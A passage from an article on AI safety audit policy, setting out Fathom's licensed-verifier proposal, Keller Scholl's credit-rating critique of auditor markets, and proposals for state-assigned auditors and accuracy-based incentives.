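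Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law. The Nimrod project supports his worry, because people there treated a safety case as a document they had to produce. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that companies run just for show.

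### The dispute over a market of auditors

The nonprofit Fathom wants governments to define safe outcomes and license independent organisations to verify them. Developers who chose to take part would gain some protection from liability. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical facts from political decisions. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system, in which private regulators could also penalise developers.

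Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks such a market would reward the wrong auditors. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares it with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one wouldn't give the top rating. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. For the same reason, Scholl expects AI verifiers to meet the minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible.

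He also doubts that customers would demand better audits. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code, because they could lose the building. Some AI customers, however, might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since other people would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe.

Supporters of licensing reply that a verifier could lose its licence if it failed to achieve the outcomes the government had set. Scholl's point about delay applies to this too. A catastrophe may come long after a bad audit, or not at all, and a lax verifier would keep its licence in the meantime. The government would need to find bad audits without waiting for an accident.

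CalMatters reports that the California group, which included Hadfield, went further and asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Together, these proposals would resemble the system in Gujarat, though without repeat checks.

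Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. That is true if verifiers compete for developers' approval. But a state could give verifiers a reason to be accurate by assigning more work, or paying more, to those whose findings are confirmed by a second check, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid for accuracy. This would work best for citations, counts and test results that a second team can reproduce. Regulators would still need another way to judge opinions about dangers that nobody has yet seen.
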